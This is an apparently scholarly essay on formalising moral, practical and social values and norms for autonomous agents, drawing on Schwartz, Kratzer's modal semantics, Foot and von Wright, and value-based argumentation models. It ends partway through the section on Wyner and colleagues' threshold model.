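# Formalising practical and social values alongside moral ones for autonomous agents

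## Values, goals, norms and conventions

An autonomous agent is a program or robot that chooses its own actions. Designers who want an agent to make acceptable choices and explain them afterwards often write values such as privacy or fairness into the formal model it reasons from, along with how much each one matters. Most of this work concerns moral values. But an agent that works among people also has to consider cost and speed, its user's tastes and local customs, and it is not obvious that one formal language can represent all of these.

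A household robot might be told to make good coffee, to greet guests with a bow, as is customary in its user's country, and to keep its user's medical condition private. These instructions look different to most people, though perhaps not to a programmer, who can write each as a line of code constraining the robot's behaviour. Bad coffee is disappointing and a botched greeting is embarrassing, but telling the guests about the diagnosis wrongs the user. The right greeting also depends on custom, so if everyone in the country started shaking hands, a bow would become the wrong greeting.

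### The basic terms

A *value* is a standard by which an agent ranks or judges states and actions. A *goal* is a state of affairs that an agent tries to bring about. For the robot, "the user has coffee" is a goal and taste is a value. The goal is achieved once the cup is on the table, but taste applies to every later cup as well, and a cup can satisfy it more or less. Schwartz, however, in *Basic Human Values*, an overview of his theory in social psychology, defines values as a kind of goal that applies across situations and varies in importance. The position paper *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents* recommends programming each value as a permanent goal, which still differs from an ordinary goal because the agent never finishes it and satisfies it to a degree.

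A *norm* is a rule that requires, forbids or permits conduct, whatever its source. "Do not tell guests about the user's health" is a norm, and privacy is the value behind it. According to Schwartz, values are more general than norms, which usually refer to specific actions or situations. *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs* (Sileno and Zurek, 2026) adds that conduct either complies with an applicable norm or violates it, whereas it can promote a value to any degree.

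A *convention*, such as bowing in greeting, is a regular way of acting that people keep to largely because others do. A convention can give rise to a norm ("bow to guests"), but many norms arise in other ways. Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues, in *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents*, distinguish social norms, which grow out of repeated behaviour and disappear when nobody follows them, from legal norms, which a group explicitly agrees on. They add that researchers on multi-agent systems usually mean legal norms when they refer to norms. An engineer can encode the greeting rule as a legal norm, but the program then doesn't represent the shared behaviour that sustains it.

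Values can also be classed as moral, practical or social. A *moral value*, such as privacy in the robot example, concerns how one ought to treat others. *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (2025) similarly describes ethical choice as taking others' interests into account in addition to one's own goals and preferences. A *practical value*, such as taste, concerns how well something serves the agent's or user's own ends. An agent realises a *social value*, such as courtesy, by acting as a group expects.

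People drew lines of this sort long before anyone programmed a robot. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality*, even small societies without writing sometimes distinguish morality from etiquette, law and religion. The lines are not clean, though. Suppose the robot bows to every guest but one. It has broken a custom, and it has also snubbed a person, so courtesy is doing moral work here. Speed is a practical value when the robot brews coffee and something closer to a moral one when it fetches an inhaler. The name of a value does not settle its kind; one has to look at what is at stake. (Whether people judge moral and conventional breaches by different criteria is a question for experiment.)

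### Ten basic values from social psychology

Modellers who do not want to invent their own list of values often use Schwartz's. He derives ten basic values from three requirements of human life: the biological needs of individuals, the coordination of social interaction, and the survival and welfare of groups. The last column below applies the definitions above and is not part of his theory.

| Value | What it aims at | Kind |
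| --- | --- | --- |
| Benevolence | welfare of the people one often deals with | moral |
| Universalism | tolerance and protection for all people and for nature | moral |
| Conformity | restraint from acts that may upset or harm others or break expectations | social, partly moral |
| Tradition | acceptance of the customs of one's culture or religion | social |
| Security | safety and stability of society, relationships and oneself | mixed |
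| Power | status, and control over people and resources | practical |
| Achievement | personal success by social standards | practical |
| Hedonism | pleasure for oneself | practical |
| Stimulation | excitement, novelty and challenge | practical |
| Self-direction | independent thought and action | practical |

The ten values form a circle. Neighbouring values have similar motivations, and values on opposite sides tend to conflict, so someone pursuing achievement will often neglect benevolence. Two axes summarise the circle: self-enhancement (power and achievement) against self-transcendence (benevolence and universalism), and openness to change against conservation. Schwartz reports evidence for this structure from 67 nations. Local researchers in 18 countries added items they thought the survey had missed, but the additions revealed no further basic value. Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues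 later divided the same circle into 19 values in *Refining the theory of basic individual values*.

Only two of the ten are plainly moral. Conformity is harder to classify because its definition covers avoiding both harm to others and mere breaches of their expectations. Schwartz notes that benevolence and conformity both produce cooperative behaviour, but benevolence gives a person an inner reason to cooperate, while conformity leads people to cooperate to avoid bad consequences for themselves. Some evidence suggests that conformity still matters morally. Myyry, Helkama and colleagues (2021), in *Explorations in Reported Moral Behaviors, Values, and Moral Emotions in Four Countries*, asked 758 students in Bulgaria, Estonia, Finland and Portugal about their values and about good and bad things they had done. Only the contrast between self-transcendence and self-enhancement predicted helpful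 behaviour, but the contrast between hedonism and conformity also helped predict transgressions. Conformity therefore seems to have more to do with refraining from wrongs than with doing good. This result is suggestive at most, because the data are self-reports and people like their reported deeds to match their reported values.

Computer scientists who use the list of ten values do not always mention that it mixes moral and non-moral values. *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents* introduces the theory as a framework of "moral values" and builds on it as such. In *Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics*, Wyner, Zurek and Stachura-Zurek (2024) note that values such as self-enhancement may have a less direct link to ethics, but they treat all values alike. Under the same definitions, an agent can reject a proposition for falling short on privacy or a cup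 of coffee for falling short on taste. Any model that adopts all ten values therefore includes non-moral ones, even if it labels them all moral.

Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) found the same mixture without starting from a list like the psychologists'. In *Values in the Wild*, they extracted 3,307 distinct values from 308,210 conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude models in February 2025. Practical values and epistemic ones (values to do with knowledge, such as accuracy) made up more than half of all occurrences, and the two most common values were helpfulness and professionalism. This may partly be because they counted any normative consideration that appeared to influence a response as a value, and because a chat assistant spends much of its time on office work. Still, a designer who modelled only the moral part of such a system's behaviour would leave out most of the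 values that guide it.

### How researchers use the word "value"

Morgan and Wyner, in *A Review of AI Agent Reasoning with Values*, surveyed research on value-based reasoning, in which an agent uses explicit or built-in values to justify its actions. They searched Web of Science, ScienceDirect and Scopus for AI papers containing the phrase "value-based reasoning" or "value-based argumentation", and picked further papers by hand from two specialist workshops. They included only open-access work in English from 2000 onwards. They kept 57 of 399 items after reading titles and abstracts, and filled in a nine-question form on each, which included how the paper defines "value", "goal" and "norm".

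In their filtering, Morgan and Wyner excluded a family of preference-based argumentation models on the grounds that they do not explicitly consider values. This may have removed work that treats practical values such as cost or taste as "preferences", which would make the field look more focused on moral values than it is.

Morgan and Wyner found that authors often use "value" without defining it, though they give no count. Authors who leave it undefined use the word for preferences of some sort, which they tacitly assume are moral. Those who do define it usually choose "abstract principles that guide behaviour", which isn't specifically moral. Morgan and Wyner themselves give power, privacy and autonomy as typical moral values, although psychologists use "power" to mean status and dominance.

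Their table of representations lists four works that leave values implicit. One of these models school admissions with the aim of educational equality, but its program has no term for equality, only facts such as whether a pupil has a disability. Thirty-six works represent each value as an object or state in the model, and often rank these by importance. Twelve use functions that take an action or future state and return a number for how well it promotes the value, and four use numerical values directly. A few works appear under two headings.

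The link between values and goals was less clear. Most authors take a goal to be a state of affairs that the agent wants, but Morgan and Wyner could not always tell whether an agent represents that state and plans towards it, or just picks the best-valued action at each step and reaches a good state without planning to. The difference matters when a good result requires a short-term loss, which an agent with an explicit goal can accept. Preferences raise a similar problem. Someone may prefer apples to oranges because they value taste, not because they value having apples, and a model that stores only the preference leaves out this reason.

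### The formal tools

The simplest way to describe a situation formally is as the set of propositions that are true in it, such as "the guest is at the door" and "the jar has beans in it". An action consists of four lists, giving what must be true beforehand, what must be false, what the action makes true and what it makes false. This format comes from STRIPS, a planning system of 1971. A planning problem has four parts, ⟨*P*, *O*, *I*, *G*⟩: the propositions, the available actions (or operators), the initial state and the goal. A planner looks for a sequence of actions that leads from *I* to a state that satisfies *G*. In plain STRIPS, any such sequence counts as a solution. If the goal is coffee on the table, a plan in which the robot reads out the medical file on the way is as good as any other. Wyner and colleagues add values to the format to screen out such plans.

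A *belief-desire-intention agent*, or BDI agent, is a program that stores beliefs, desires and intentions. Its beliefs are what it treats as true, though they may be false; its desires are outcomes it may pursue; its intentions are what it has committed to doing. Programmers usually write the agent's plans in advance, and the agent selects among them. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) describes desires as covering "goals, preferences, and values", which shows how easy it is to conflate these terms.

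BDI agents have handled purely practical values for some time. In *Why Bad Coffee?*, Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues give the example of an academic visiting another university who can get bad free coffee from a kitchen, good free coffee from a colleague's office, or very good coffee from a shop at a price. Each option is annotated with its quality, cost and distance. These annotations record *valuings*, the positive or negative features of a particular option, and the agent uses them both to choose and to explain its choice ("I had money, and the shop has the best coffee"). When 109 people ranked five explanations of the agent's behaviour, they preferred those that cited specific valuings, or valuings along with beliefs, over those that cited only beliefs. Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues had already put user preferences and moral values into one BDI model in *No Pizza for You* (2017),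 and *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) still builds its explanations from desires, beliefs and valuings.

Formalising norms requires *deontic operators*, symbols for "it is obligatory that", "it is permitted that" and "it is forbidden that", usually O, P and F. The standard treatment can define the other two from O: an act is forbidden if its omission is obligatory, and permitted if it is not forbidden. A designer still has to decide how to treat acts that no rule covers. Sileno and Zurek allow either of two defaults. Either everything not forbidden is acceptable, or only what some rule explicitly permits or requires is acceptable. The robot's orders become O(*bow*), F(*disclose*) and, optionally, O(*make good coffee*).

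### Three senses of "the same formal language"

Writing those three formulas side by side is easy, and it proves rather little. "The same formal language" can mean at least three things.

The model has one vocabulary for states, actions, values and rules, and it can express every demand on the agent in that vocabulary. This is easy to achieve because the notation allows a symbol such as *v*₁ to stand for either privacy or taste.

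If different kinds of values and norms share the same rules of inference, whatever follows from a statement about one kind also follows from a statement of the same form about another. A designer can test this by substituting one value for another in a rule such as "discard any action that falls short on a value". Applied to privacy, the rule correctly stops the robot from disclosing the diagnosis. Applied to taste, it stops the robot from serving any coffee when only instant is left. If the designer wants the first conclusion but not the second, privacy and taste need different rules of inference, even if they are written in the same symbols.

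Two values are on the same scale of comparison when the model specifies how a gain on one compares with a loss on the other. For example, it might specify how much better a coffee would have to taste to excuse a small breach of privacy, or that no improvement would be enough. A common range of numbers does not provide this. *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents* argues for one grading scale across all values, preferably bounded, running from complete neglect to perfect compliance. Taste and privacy might both score 0.8 on such a scale, but that does not mean losing 0.1 of one matters as much as losing 0.1 of the other. To compare those losses, the model also needs weights or an order of priority.

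These senses come apart in published models. Sileno and Zurek define both norms and values over the same states *S* and actions *A*. A norm maps a state and an action to "forbidden", "permitted" or "obligatory", and a value maps them to a number. The symbols are common, but the reasoning differs, because norms mark out a region of acceptable conduct, *AR*, and values rank what is left inside it:

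*a*\*(*s*) = arg max *v*\*(*s*, *a*), subject to (*s*, *a*) ∈ *AR*

Here *v*\* combines all the separate values into one number using a function Γ, whose form Sileno and Zurek leave open. The values therefore share a scale. Norms are not weighed on this scale unless they conflict and leave no acceptable action, in which case weighing the values helps to decide which norm to set aside. A designer can also turn a value into a norm by forbidding any action that scores below a threshold. Sileno and Zurek point out that this loses information, because the robot could still identify an acceptable coffee but could no longer rank two acceptable ones.

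*Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues, 2026) describes a network of medical sensors worn on the body. Its design separates goals that express values, such as autonomy, from functional goals, such as collecting vital signs. The software translates both types into rules of the form "when this happens, then do that", and a single checker looks for contradictions among them. It found one between a patient's newly restricted consent and an outdoor monitoring task already under way. The two types of goal share symbols and inferences but have no common scale, so the checker can detect the conflict between consent and monitoring but cannot rank them. The patient, doctors and engineers have to negotiate which takes priority.

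## Whether moral, practical and conventional "ought" share one meaning

The formulas F(*disclose*), O(*bow*) and O(*make good coffee*) all use the same small set of operators. This is harmless if "ought" means the same thing in morality, etiquette and practical advice. If it means three different things, someone reasoning with the shared symbols may draw a conclusion from one kind of "ought" that holds only for another. The standard theory in linguistics gives the word a single meaning. Philosophers have mostly argued about whether a moral "ought" has an authority that the "ought" of table manners lacks, which is a separate question.

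### Kratzer's account

The linguist Angelika Kratzer proposed in *What ‘must’ and ‘can’ must and can mean* (1977) that words like "must" and "can" each have one relative meaning, and that context settles what they are relative to. Without an account like this, English would need separate "musts" for duties, goals and what the evidence suggests. Kaufmann points out in *Priority modality* (2026) that it would also need endless subtypes, such as a "must" for Connecticut law, one for Massachusetts law and one for the house rules at a friend's place. Speakers can make the reading explicit with a phrase such as "according to state law" or "in view of what you want", but they usually leave it to context.

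In the mature version of the theory, context supplies two things. The *modal base* *f* gives the relevant facts, and so narrows the possible worlds (complete ways things could be) to those that fit them. The *ordering source* *g* gives a set of propositions describing an ideal, such as what happens when everyone obeys the law or when someone gets what they want. It ranks the remaining worlds. Seen from a world *w*, a world *u* is at least as good as a world *v* under this condition:

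{*p* ∈ *g*(*w*) : *p* is true at *v*} ⊆ {*p* ∈ *g*(*w*) : *p* is true at *u*}

In words, *u* satisfies every part of the ideal that *v* satisfies, and perhaps more. The best worlds are those that fit the facts and have no strictly better rival. "Ought *p*" is true if *p* holds in all the best worlds, and "may *p*" is true if *p* holds in at least one. (This assumes that there are best worlds, rather than an endless series of better ones.)

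Suppose Ken is making coffee when a guest arrives. The guest feels faint and needs a chair, the pot is about to boil over, and local custom requires a host to bow before doing anything else. Ken can attend to only one of these first. Someone says, "Ken ought to bow first."

| Reading | Ordering source | Best worlds | "Ken ought to bow first" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moral | the guest does not have to stand while faint | Ken fetches the chair first | false |
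| Practical | the coffee does not boil over | Ken sees to the pot first | false |
| Etiquette | the guest receives a bow before anything else | Ken bows first | true |

Only the ordering source changes from row to row, while the facts and the definition of "ought" stay the same. The facts still matter, because if the guest were perfectly well, all three worlds would satisfy the moral ideal and Ken would be morally free to start with any of the three.

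If all three ideals go into one ordering source, no world is better than another, because each satisfies exactly one ideal. All three worlds therefore count as best. Ken may start with the bow, the chair or the pot, but it is false of each that he ought to start with it. Adding more moral ideals would not help the guest, because the definition ranks worlds only by whether one set of satisfied ideals contains another, not by the number or weight of the ideals.

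Kratzer's account therefore supports the first two senses of "the same language" well. All three readings share a vocabulary and rules of inference. For example, if Ken ought to bow and smile, he ought to smile, whichever ideal applies. The account does not support a common scale, so anyone who wants the chair to come first has to add an order of priority or a set of weights.

The account also requires some translation, because a rule such as "hosts must bow" contains the word that the theory is meant to explain. The ordering source therefore has to contain a plain description of what happens when hosts comply. Kaufmann discusses an objection by Nauze, who noticed that real statutes are full of words like "forbidden" and "shall". One Massachusetts provision he quotes sets a fine for anyone who sells cigarettes to minors, but never describes lawful conduct. A description of full compliance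 would leave out the fine. Kaufmann does not find the objection damning, but she concludes that theorists have to "reverse engineer" the ideal from the legal text.

Condoravdi and van der Torre (2016) list normalcy in their course slides as one of the ideals that an ordering source can encode, along with lawfulness, goodness, desires and goals. "Should" can express a prediction, as in "He should be in his office by now", or a demand, as in "You should be in your office on time!" A sentence about a custom, such as "Guests should bow", could be either, since a convention is both something people regularly do and something they expect of each other.

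### Linguistic evidence against a single meaning

The theory looks natural in English because "must", "may" and "ought" each have so many uses. In St'át'imcets, a Salish language, by contrast, each modal word fixes the type of reading but not whether it expresses necessity or possibility. Korean and Japanese tend to mark both distinctions. Kaufmann notes that the standard theory can accommodate these languages, though some linguists think it loses much of its appeal.

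English sometimes separates duties from goals. Two neighbours who dislike fences, but whose city requires one, can say "We need to put up a fence." They cannot use "We need a fence" to report the same situation, because it suggests that they want one. This contrast would be hard to explain if duties were just another kind of goal.

Other proposed ambiguities in "ought" do not match the division between moral and practical. Kaufmann describes Schroeder's view that "Larry ought to win the lottery" evaluates a state of affairs, whereas "Larry ought to buy a lottery ticket" can be advice to Larry, who is accountable for following it. One could draw the same distinction between two moral claims, "there ought to be world peace" and "you ought to keep your promise".

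Uncertainty also causes problems for Kratzer's definition. In a puzzle made famous by Kolodny and MacFarlane, ten miners are trapped in one of two shafts, and nobody outside knows which. The rescuers can block one shaft against the flood. Blocking the right shaft saves all ten miners, blocking the wrong one drowns all ten, and blocking neither drowns one. Many people judge that the rescuers ought to block neither. Kratzer's definition implies that they ought to block whichever shaft the miners are in, because the miners' location is one of the facts. Cariani and colleagues add a third contextual ingredient, the set of actions open to the agent, and judge each action by what is guaranteed to follow from it. Kaufmann objects that this builds a cautious decision rule into the meaning of "ought", when people can use the word to argue about whether to be cautious. Cariani and colleagues reply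 that the rule can stay flexible. The same problem would arise if the shafts held coffee beans instead of miners, so it gives no reason to separate a moral "ought" from a practical one.

### "If you want to go to Harlem"

A better reason to separate them comes from advice such as "If you want to go to Harlem, you ought to take the A train." The example comes from Sæbø's *Necessary Conditions in a Natural Language*, which uses "must" instead of "ought to", while most later authors use "have to". Von Wright had earlier discussed "If the house is to be made habitable, it ought to be heated", which states that heating is a necessary condition for habitability.

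In Kratzer's theory, an if-clause narrows the modal base. "If you want to go to Harlem, you ought to take the A train" should then mean that, among the worlds where you want to go to Harlem, those that best fit your desires are worlds where you take the A train. But the theory ranks these worlds by the desires you actually have. Suppose you want to go to Hoboken, which requires a different train, and have no interest in Harlem. The theory then makes the sentence false, even though the advice about the A train is still correct.

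Not every sentence of the form "If you want X, you should do Y" states a means to an end. Sæbø's survey *Anankastic conditionals* repeats two examples from Hare. "If you want sugar in your soup, you should ask the waiter" gives a way to get sugar, but "If you want sugar in your soup, you should get tested for diabetes" recommends a test because the wish may be a symptom.

Sæbø's early solution was to add going to Harlem directly to the ordering source. This gives the right result but uses only part of the if-clause, whereas a sentence's meaning should come from all of its parts. Several later accounts assume a second, unspoken "must" that ranges over what the speaker knows. The sentence then concerns situations in which you actually want to go to Harlem, and worlds are ranked by your desires in those situations. But if you still want to go to Hoboken in those situations, the two desires conflict,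 you go to Hoboken in some of the best worlds, and the sentence is false again.

Von Fintel and Iatridou (2006) discuss the same examples in *Anankastic Conditionals and Related Matters*. As Kaufmann reports it, they propose that the practical "ought" takes an additional argument, a designated goal. "To get to Harlem you have to take the A train" is true if you take the A train in every feasible world where you reach Harlem. The same sentence with "ought" is true if you take it in the best of those worlds. This explains why, if two routes are equally quick but the A train would also let you meet your favourite footballer, you ought to take it but don't have to. According to Kaufmann, the proposal gives up a unified meaning, since moral "ought" takes no such argument.

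Condoravdi and Lauer (2016), in *Anankastic conditionals are just conditionals*, attribute the peculiarity to "want" instead. They give the word a special reading that covers only desires a person is set to act on, which override their other desires. Phillips-Brown, in *Anankastic conditionals are still a mystery*, replies that this does not solve the problem of conflicting goals in general, because on the special reading nobody can want two things they believe to be incompatible.

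The most recent of these accounts, Chen and Hacquard's *A pragmatic solution to anankastic conditionals* (2025), shows that the pattern extends beyond wants. The claim that Al must move her car if the law mandates street cleaning on Thursdays can convey that Thursday cleaning itself requires Al to move it. "If Sherlock thinks the crime occurred at 6pm, Al must be the culprit" works similarly. The effect seems to vanish when the wish in the Harlem sentence is Mary's rather than yours, because her wishes don't settle what yours require. Chen and Hacquard conclude that listeners infer from "you want to go to Harlem" that, given your wants, you must go there, which removes the Hoboken worlds.

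If a practical "ought" has an extra slot, it has its own rules of inference, so it isn't part of "the same language" in the second sense. The street-cleaning example is evidence against the extra slot, since a legal "must" behaves the same way without depending on any goal of Al's. The question is still open, because Sæbø's survey found no consensus and Chen and Hacquard's proposal is only a year old.

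Finlay (2021), in *Oughts and Ends*, argues that "ought" has a single meaning. He treats every "ought" as relative to some end, and analyses a practical "ought" as a statement about what is probable, given that the end is to come about. Moral uses are then rhetorical, because the speaker leaves the end unstated and talks as if everyone shared it. On this account the same rules of inference would apply to every "ought", but many philosophers would say that it leaves out what is distinctive about morality.

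### Foot's argument from etiquette

Kant held that moral rules are *categorical imperatives*, which apply to people regardless of what they want, whereas *hypothetical imperatives* apply only given a person's desires or interests. Ordinary usage seems to fit this distinction. Foot, in *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972), gives the example of telling a traveller that he should take a certain train home. We withdraw the "should" if he turns out to be going elsewhere, but we don't withdraw a moral "should" on learning that someone doesn't care about morality.

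Foot objects that etiquette works in the same way. The rule that an invitation written in the third person should be answered in the third person still applies to someone who thinks it is nonsense. A club secretary who tells a member not to bring ladies into the smoking room does not apologise on learning that the member is resigning tomorrow. Nobody concludes that club rules have the special dignity Kant claimed for morality, so the absence of an "if you want" clause cannot show that moral rules have it either.

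Defenders of Kant must mean something more. Foot takes them to mean that moral considerations give everyone a reason to act, whereas those of etiquette lack any "automatic reason-giving force", and she asks for a proof. She had put the difficulty as a dilemma in an earlier paper, *In Defence of the Hypothetical Imperative* (1971). If a "should" with no "if" clause always gives reasons, people can create reasons by making up any silly set of rules. If it does not, someone has to explain why the moral "should" is an exception.

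Being inescapable does not distinguish morality from manners, since a rude person remains rude however little he cares about manners. The phrase "have to" normally refers to force, a penalty or a role we have accepted, and Kantians mean none of these when they say we "have to" be moral. Foot suspects that the phrase expresses a feeling produced by strict moral teaching. A person can feel bound without being bound, just as he can feel as if he is falling without moving downward. Someone who rejects morality may be a villain, she says, but he need not be inconsistent or irrational, because he may be achieving exactly what he wants.

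One worry is that nobody could be truly moral on this view, since a moral person does what is right because it is right. Foot answers that a person may simply care about other people's suffering and want to relieve it, which is what charity is. She grants that people who do not care about it morally ought to, but denies that this fact alone gives them a reason. She compares moral people to volunteers, and recalls the citizens of Leningrad, who withstood a siege without worrying that their loyalty to the city was merely contingent. She does think morality differs from etiquette in that liberty and justice inspire a devotion that good form hardly does.

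Kantians can still reply by proving that immoral action is irrational. Foot accepts that such a proof would succeed against her, but thinks Kant's own attempt fails. *Foot-Notes*, an early comment on the 1971 paper, argues instead that it would be silly to follow a rule of etiquette if nobody had any desire or interest connected with it, whereas a moral "should" can rest on the nature of the act, such as depriving an innocent person of life, regardless of anyone's desires. This is a real difference in what supports the two kinds of rule, but Foot could still ask why the nature of the act gives a reason to someone who is indifferent to it. She later rejected the comparison with etiquette, according to Women in Parenthesis (2021), a project that publishes teaching material on her work.

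Foot's later view does not undo the point about grammar, which is narrow and seems correct. It supports using the same rules of inference for moral and conventional demands, because both still apply when the agent's wants change. Practical advice does not, so the distinction Foot finds in ordinary speech groups etiquette with morality. Kratzer's theory can accommodate this by letting the agent's goals make up the practical ordering source, so that the ranking changes when the goals do.

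### Formal and authoritative normativity

Philosophers now describe Foot's distinction as one between *formal* and *authoritative* (or robust) normativity. A standard is formally normative if conduct can meet or breach it, as is true of morality, etiquette and the rules of a smoking room. It is authoritatively normative if it also gives people a real reason to comply. Most people would say that morality does this and that smoking-room rules do not.

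Philosophers have found it difficult to say what the extra claim amounts to. McPherson and Plunkett (2024) think the most promising approach is to characterise authoritative concepts by their function in our thinking, rather than to define them in other terms. Howard and Laskowski, in *Robust vs Formal Normativity II*, accept that moral obligations seem more significant than those of etiquette, but argue that the notion of authoritative normativity has too little theoretical use to be worth keeping.

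Formal normativity is enough to justify a common vocabulary in a formal language and, in Kratzer's theory, common inferences. Her definitions do not represent authority, so a moral ideal and a club rule enter the ordering source in the same way. A modeller could label some ideals as authoritative, but the label would have no effect unless it changed which conclusions follow or which ideals take priority.

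### Von Wright on the kinds of good

A priority among ideals would be easier to justify if everything good were good in the same respect, so that a moral act and a pleasant cup of coffee simply had different amounts of it. Georg Henrik von Wright argued against this in *The Varieties of Goodness* (1963). He distinguished several forms of goodness by the way people use the word:

- *Instrumental* goodness belongs to things that serve a purpose well, such as a good knife.
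- *Technical* goodness is skill, as in a good chess player.
- *Medical* goodness belongs to organs and faculties, such as good eyes or a good memory.
- *Beneficial* things promote the welfare of some being, as exercise does. This is part of a wider category of usefulness, which also covers good plans and good luck.
- *Hedonic* goodness is pleasantness, as in a good apple or a good joke.

Von Wright was certain that the forms of goodness are not species of one general good, in the way that humans and dogs are species of mammal. If they were, all good things would share a feature, and further features would distinguish the types. He admitted that he did not "know how to argue conclusively" for this view. He had better arguments against the opposite idea, that "good" is merely ambiguous. The two meanings of "port", a harbour and a wine, are an accident of English, but the French *bon*, the Russian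 *dobrij* and the Greek *agathos* cover much the same range as "good", and it would be odd if so many languages had the same accident. He also denied that the uses of "good" are related by analogy. A deep thought is deep only by comparison with something like a deep well, but neither a good knife nor a good apple is good in a borrowed sense.

Von Wright does not list moral goodness as a separate form of goodness. He thought it secondary and proposed to define it through the beneficial. Jakola describes the core idea as promoting or protecting the good of some being. The place of manners is even less certain, because von Wright includes "good manners" among the phrases he leaves readers to classify themselves.

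Wiggins (2009) finds more order in the list. He treats a being's faring well as the central case of goodness and explains other uses by their relation to it. He thinks this works fairly well for medical, technical and instrumental goodness, and for the beneficial and the useful, but he treats hedonic and ethical goodness separately. Even if he is right, relating the meanings in this way doesn't provide a common unit for measuring them. A wine can be delicious but bad for the drinker, and we can't tell from either account how much pleasure would make up for a given amount of harm.

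Von Wright's work therefore counts against assuming a common scale, but it is compatible with a shared vocabulary. It also shows that "practical value" covers different kinds of goodness, because taste is hedonic and speed is usually a matter of usefulness. If moral goodness depends on benefit, some inferences from what benefits people to what is morally good have no parallel for taste. That gives some reason to doubt that "ought" has one meaning in the second sense as well.

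### What one ought to do, all things considered

People seem to compare these goods anyway. In Plato's story, Gyges finds a ring that makes him invisible and uses it to seize a throne. Suppose murdering the king would serve his interests but morality forbids it. It is natural to ask what he ought to do, all things considered. Philosophers call this "ought", which has no qualification such as "morally" or "prudentially", the "ought *simpliciter*".

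David Copp argued in 1997 that the question has no answer. Case's *Normative Pluralism Worthy of the Name Is False* quotes him as writing that in such conflicts "there is no fact as to what a person ought simpliciter to do". Copp argues, in outline, that a standpoint able to judge between morality and self-interest would need an authority that both of them lack. If it has this authority only by its own standards, it is no better placed than morality, which also ranks first by its own standards. If a further standard confers the authority, that standard is supreme instead. Foot had reached a similar conclusion in 1971. She attached subscripts to "should", one for morality and one for etiquette, and wrote that she had never met anyone who could explain a "free floating and unsubscripted" "should".

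Evan Tiffany defended a broader pluralism in 2007. On his view, all standpoints, including etiquette, are equal, and each gives reasons that are authoritative only from its own perspective. People may divide up the standpoints more or less as they like. Copp gives criteria for which standpoints matter, so he can deny that the smoking-room rules compete with morality, but he has to defend those criteria without appealing to an overall ranking.

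Case and other critics think pluralism is false. A well-known objection is based on cases where a trivial demand of one kind conflicts with a weighty demand of another. Suppose someone can save a drowning stranger from a pond, but would ruin a pair of shoes and gain nothing, so self-interest favours keeping the shoes. Almost everyone would say that the person plainly ought to wade in, without adding "but only morally speaking". Pluralists can answer that this is a moral verdict with the word "morally" left out. That reply is consistent, but it implies that we only seem to be weighing a life against a pair of shoes, which is hard to accept. The objection is weaker in close cases, where there is no obvious verdict to explain.

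Other defenders of a common standpoint say that the conflict is only apparent, because morality and self-interest each contribute considerations, and a judgement made from one standpoint need not commit anyone to acting on it. On another view, a person torn between the two is not asking about any "ought", since they could know everything that each standpoint requires, and even what both require together, and still have to decide.

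The dispute affects only the common scale, not the other two senses, because pluralists apply the same logic to the moral and prudential "ought". If pluralists are right, a modeller can still rank privacy above taste or give both a weight, but no fact about what one ought to do *simpliciter* makes that ranking correct. If their critics are right, some rankings are mistaken. The pond example would rule out any ranking that puts shoes before lives, but it helps little in deciding how much extra cost should excuse a small discourtesy.

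## One set of weighted values for every kind

Several formal models of values do not record whether a value is moral, practical or social. They represent each value as a name with a weight, and the reasoning depends only on the weight. A designer who used one of these models for the household robot would put privacy, courtesy and taste in the same list and give each one a weight.

### The case for leaving the kinds out

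If privacy should usually outweigh taste, the designer can give privacy a higher weight, which makes the label "moral" unnecessary. A fixed label could even do harm, because a value such as speed can be of different kinds in different tasks. The designer can raise the weight of speed for emergencies without deciding what kind of value it is.

A single list also makes an agent's decisions consistent. Cranefield and colleagues give the example of someone who is trying to lose weight but eats cake on his birthday. He would still do better to walk to the shop for the cake than to drive. Health matters to his choice of transport as well as food, and an agent with one list can apply that value to both.

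Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Value-based Argumentation*, offer another argument, based on how reasonable people can disagree. They point out that questions of fact have right answers, because there is only one actual world. People deciding what to do are choosing among possible futures, so they can disagree without either being mistaken. They count tastes among the legitimate grounds for such disagreement. Preferring vanilla ice cream to chocolate may seem strange, but it is not irrational, and they treat a preference for equality over economic growth the same way. They use "value" to cover all these preferences.

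A model can represent someone's priorities without endorsing them, so it can include both a preference for cruelty and a preference for vanilla, even though many people would deny that the two are alike. The model Wyner and colleagues propose only works out which actions are acceptable to an agent, given that agent's values. They say they are not proposing a "moral machine" that finds the best moral position.

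The most persuasive argument comes from a case about two diabetics, which Atkinson and Bench-Capon adapt from earlier writers in *Addressing Moral Problems Through Practical Reasoning*. Hal has lost his insulin through no fault of his own and will die without some. He can take Carla's without her permission. Suppose he has enough money to replace it and she has none, so she will die unless he pays her back. The model contains two values, life and freedom, each represented separately for Hal and Carla. A person loses freedom by running out of money.

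If Hal ranks both his life and his freedom above Carla's life, he takes the insulin and keeps his money. If he ranks their lives equally, and above the freedom of either, he takes the insulin and pays. Atkinson and Bench-Capon use the selfish ranking to work out what Hal *prudentially* should do and the impartial one to work out what he *morally* should do. The values, states and actions are the same in both cases. On this account, "moral" describes how an agent ranks different people's interests, so particular values don't need to be labelled moral.

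However, the model can produce two different answers only if it records whose life and whose freedom are at stake. This is close to the distinction between moral and practical values, which also depends on whose interests are at stake. The case shows that a designer can do without the word "moral" as long as the model represents who is affected. Wyner and colleagues' model has no separate place for this information, although a designer could enter "Hal's life" and "Carla's life" as two values.

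### A threshold for every value

Wyner and colleagues call their approach *value-based formal reasoning*. It uses a finite, ordered scale of weights, such as 1, 2 and 3, in two places.

The agent's *value profile* gives each value *v* a weight *T*(*v*), which is how important that value is to the agent. The agent also assesses every proposition *p* on every value, which gives a weight *w*(*v*, *p*). For the robot, *T*(taste) is how much taste matters in general, and *w*(taste, "the guest has instant coffee") is how well instant coffee does on taste.

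The agent then compares the two weights. It accepts a proposition only if the proposition does not fall short on any value:

*A* = {*p* : for every value *v*, it is not the case that *w*(*v*, *p*) < *T*(*v*)}

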